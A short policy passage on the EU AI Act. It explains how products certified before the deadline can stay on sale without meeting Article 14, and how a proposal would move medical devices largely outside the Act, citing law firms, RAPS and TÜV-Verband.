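Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that companies can keep selling a type of system that was lawfully on the market before the deadline, without new obligations, as long as its design does not change significantly. A product certified in 2026 could therefore stay on sale after August 2028 without meeting Article 14. This also gives companies a reason to delay major improvements, since a product whose design changed significantly would have to meet the full requirements.

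The duty may never apply directly to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to a part of the AI Act where, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, very few of the Act's provisions would still apply to them. The European Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's text when it voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, as RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports. TÜV-Verband, a German association whose members include device certifiers, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients, though its members have a commercial interest in more testing. If the exemption becomes law, patients with unreviewed results will be protected mainly by medical device law and the conditions that notified bodies attach to each certificate.
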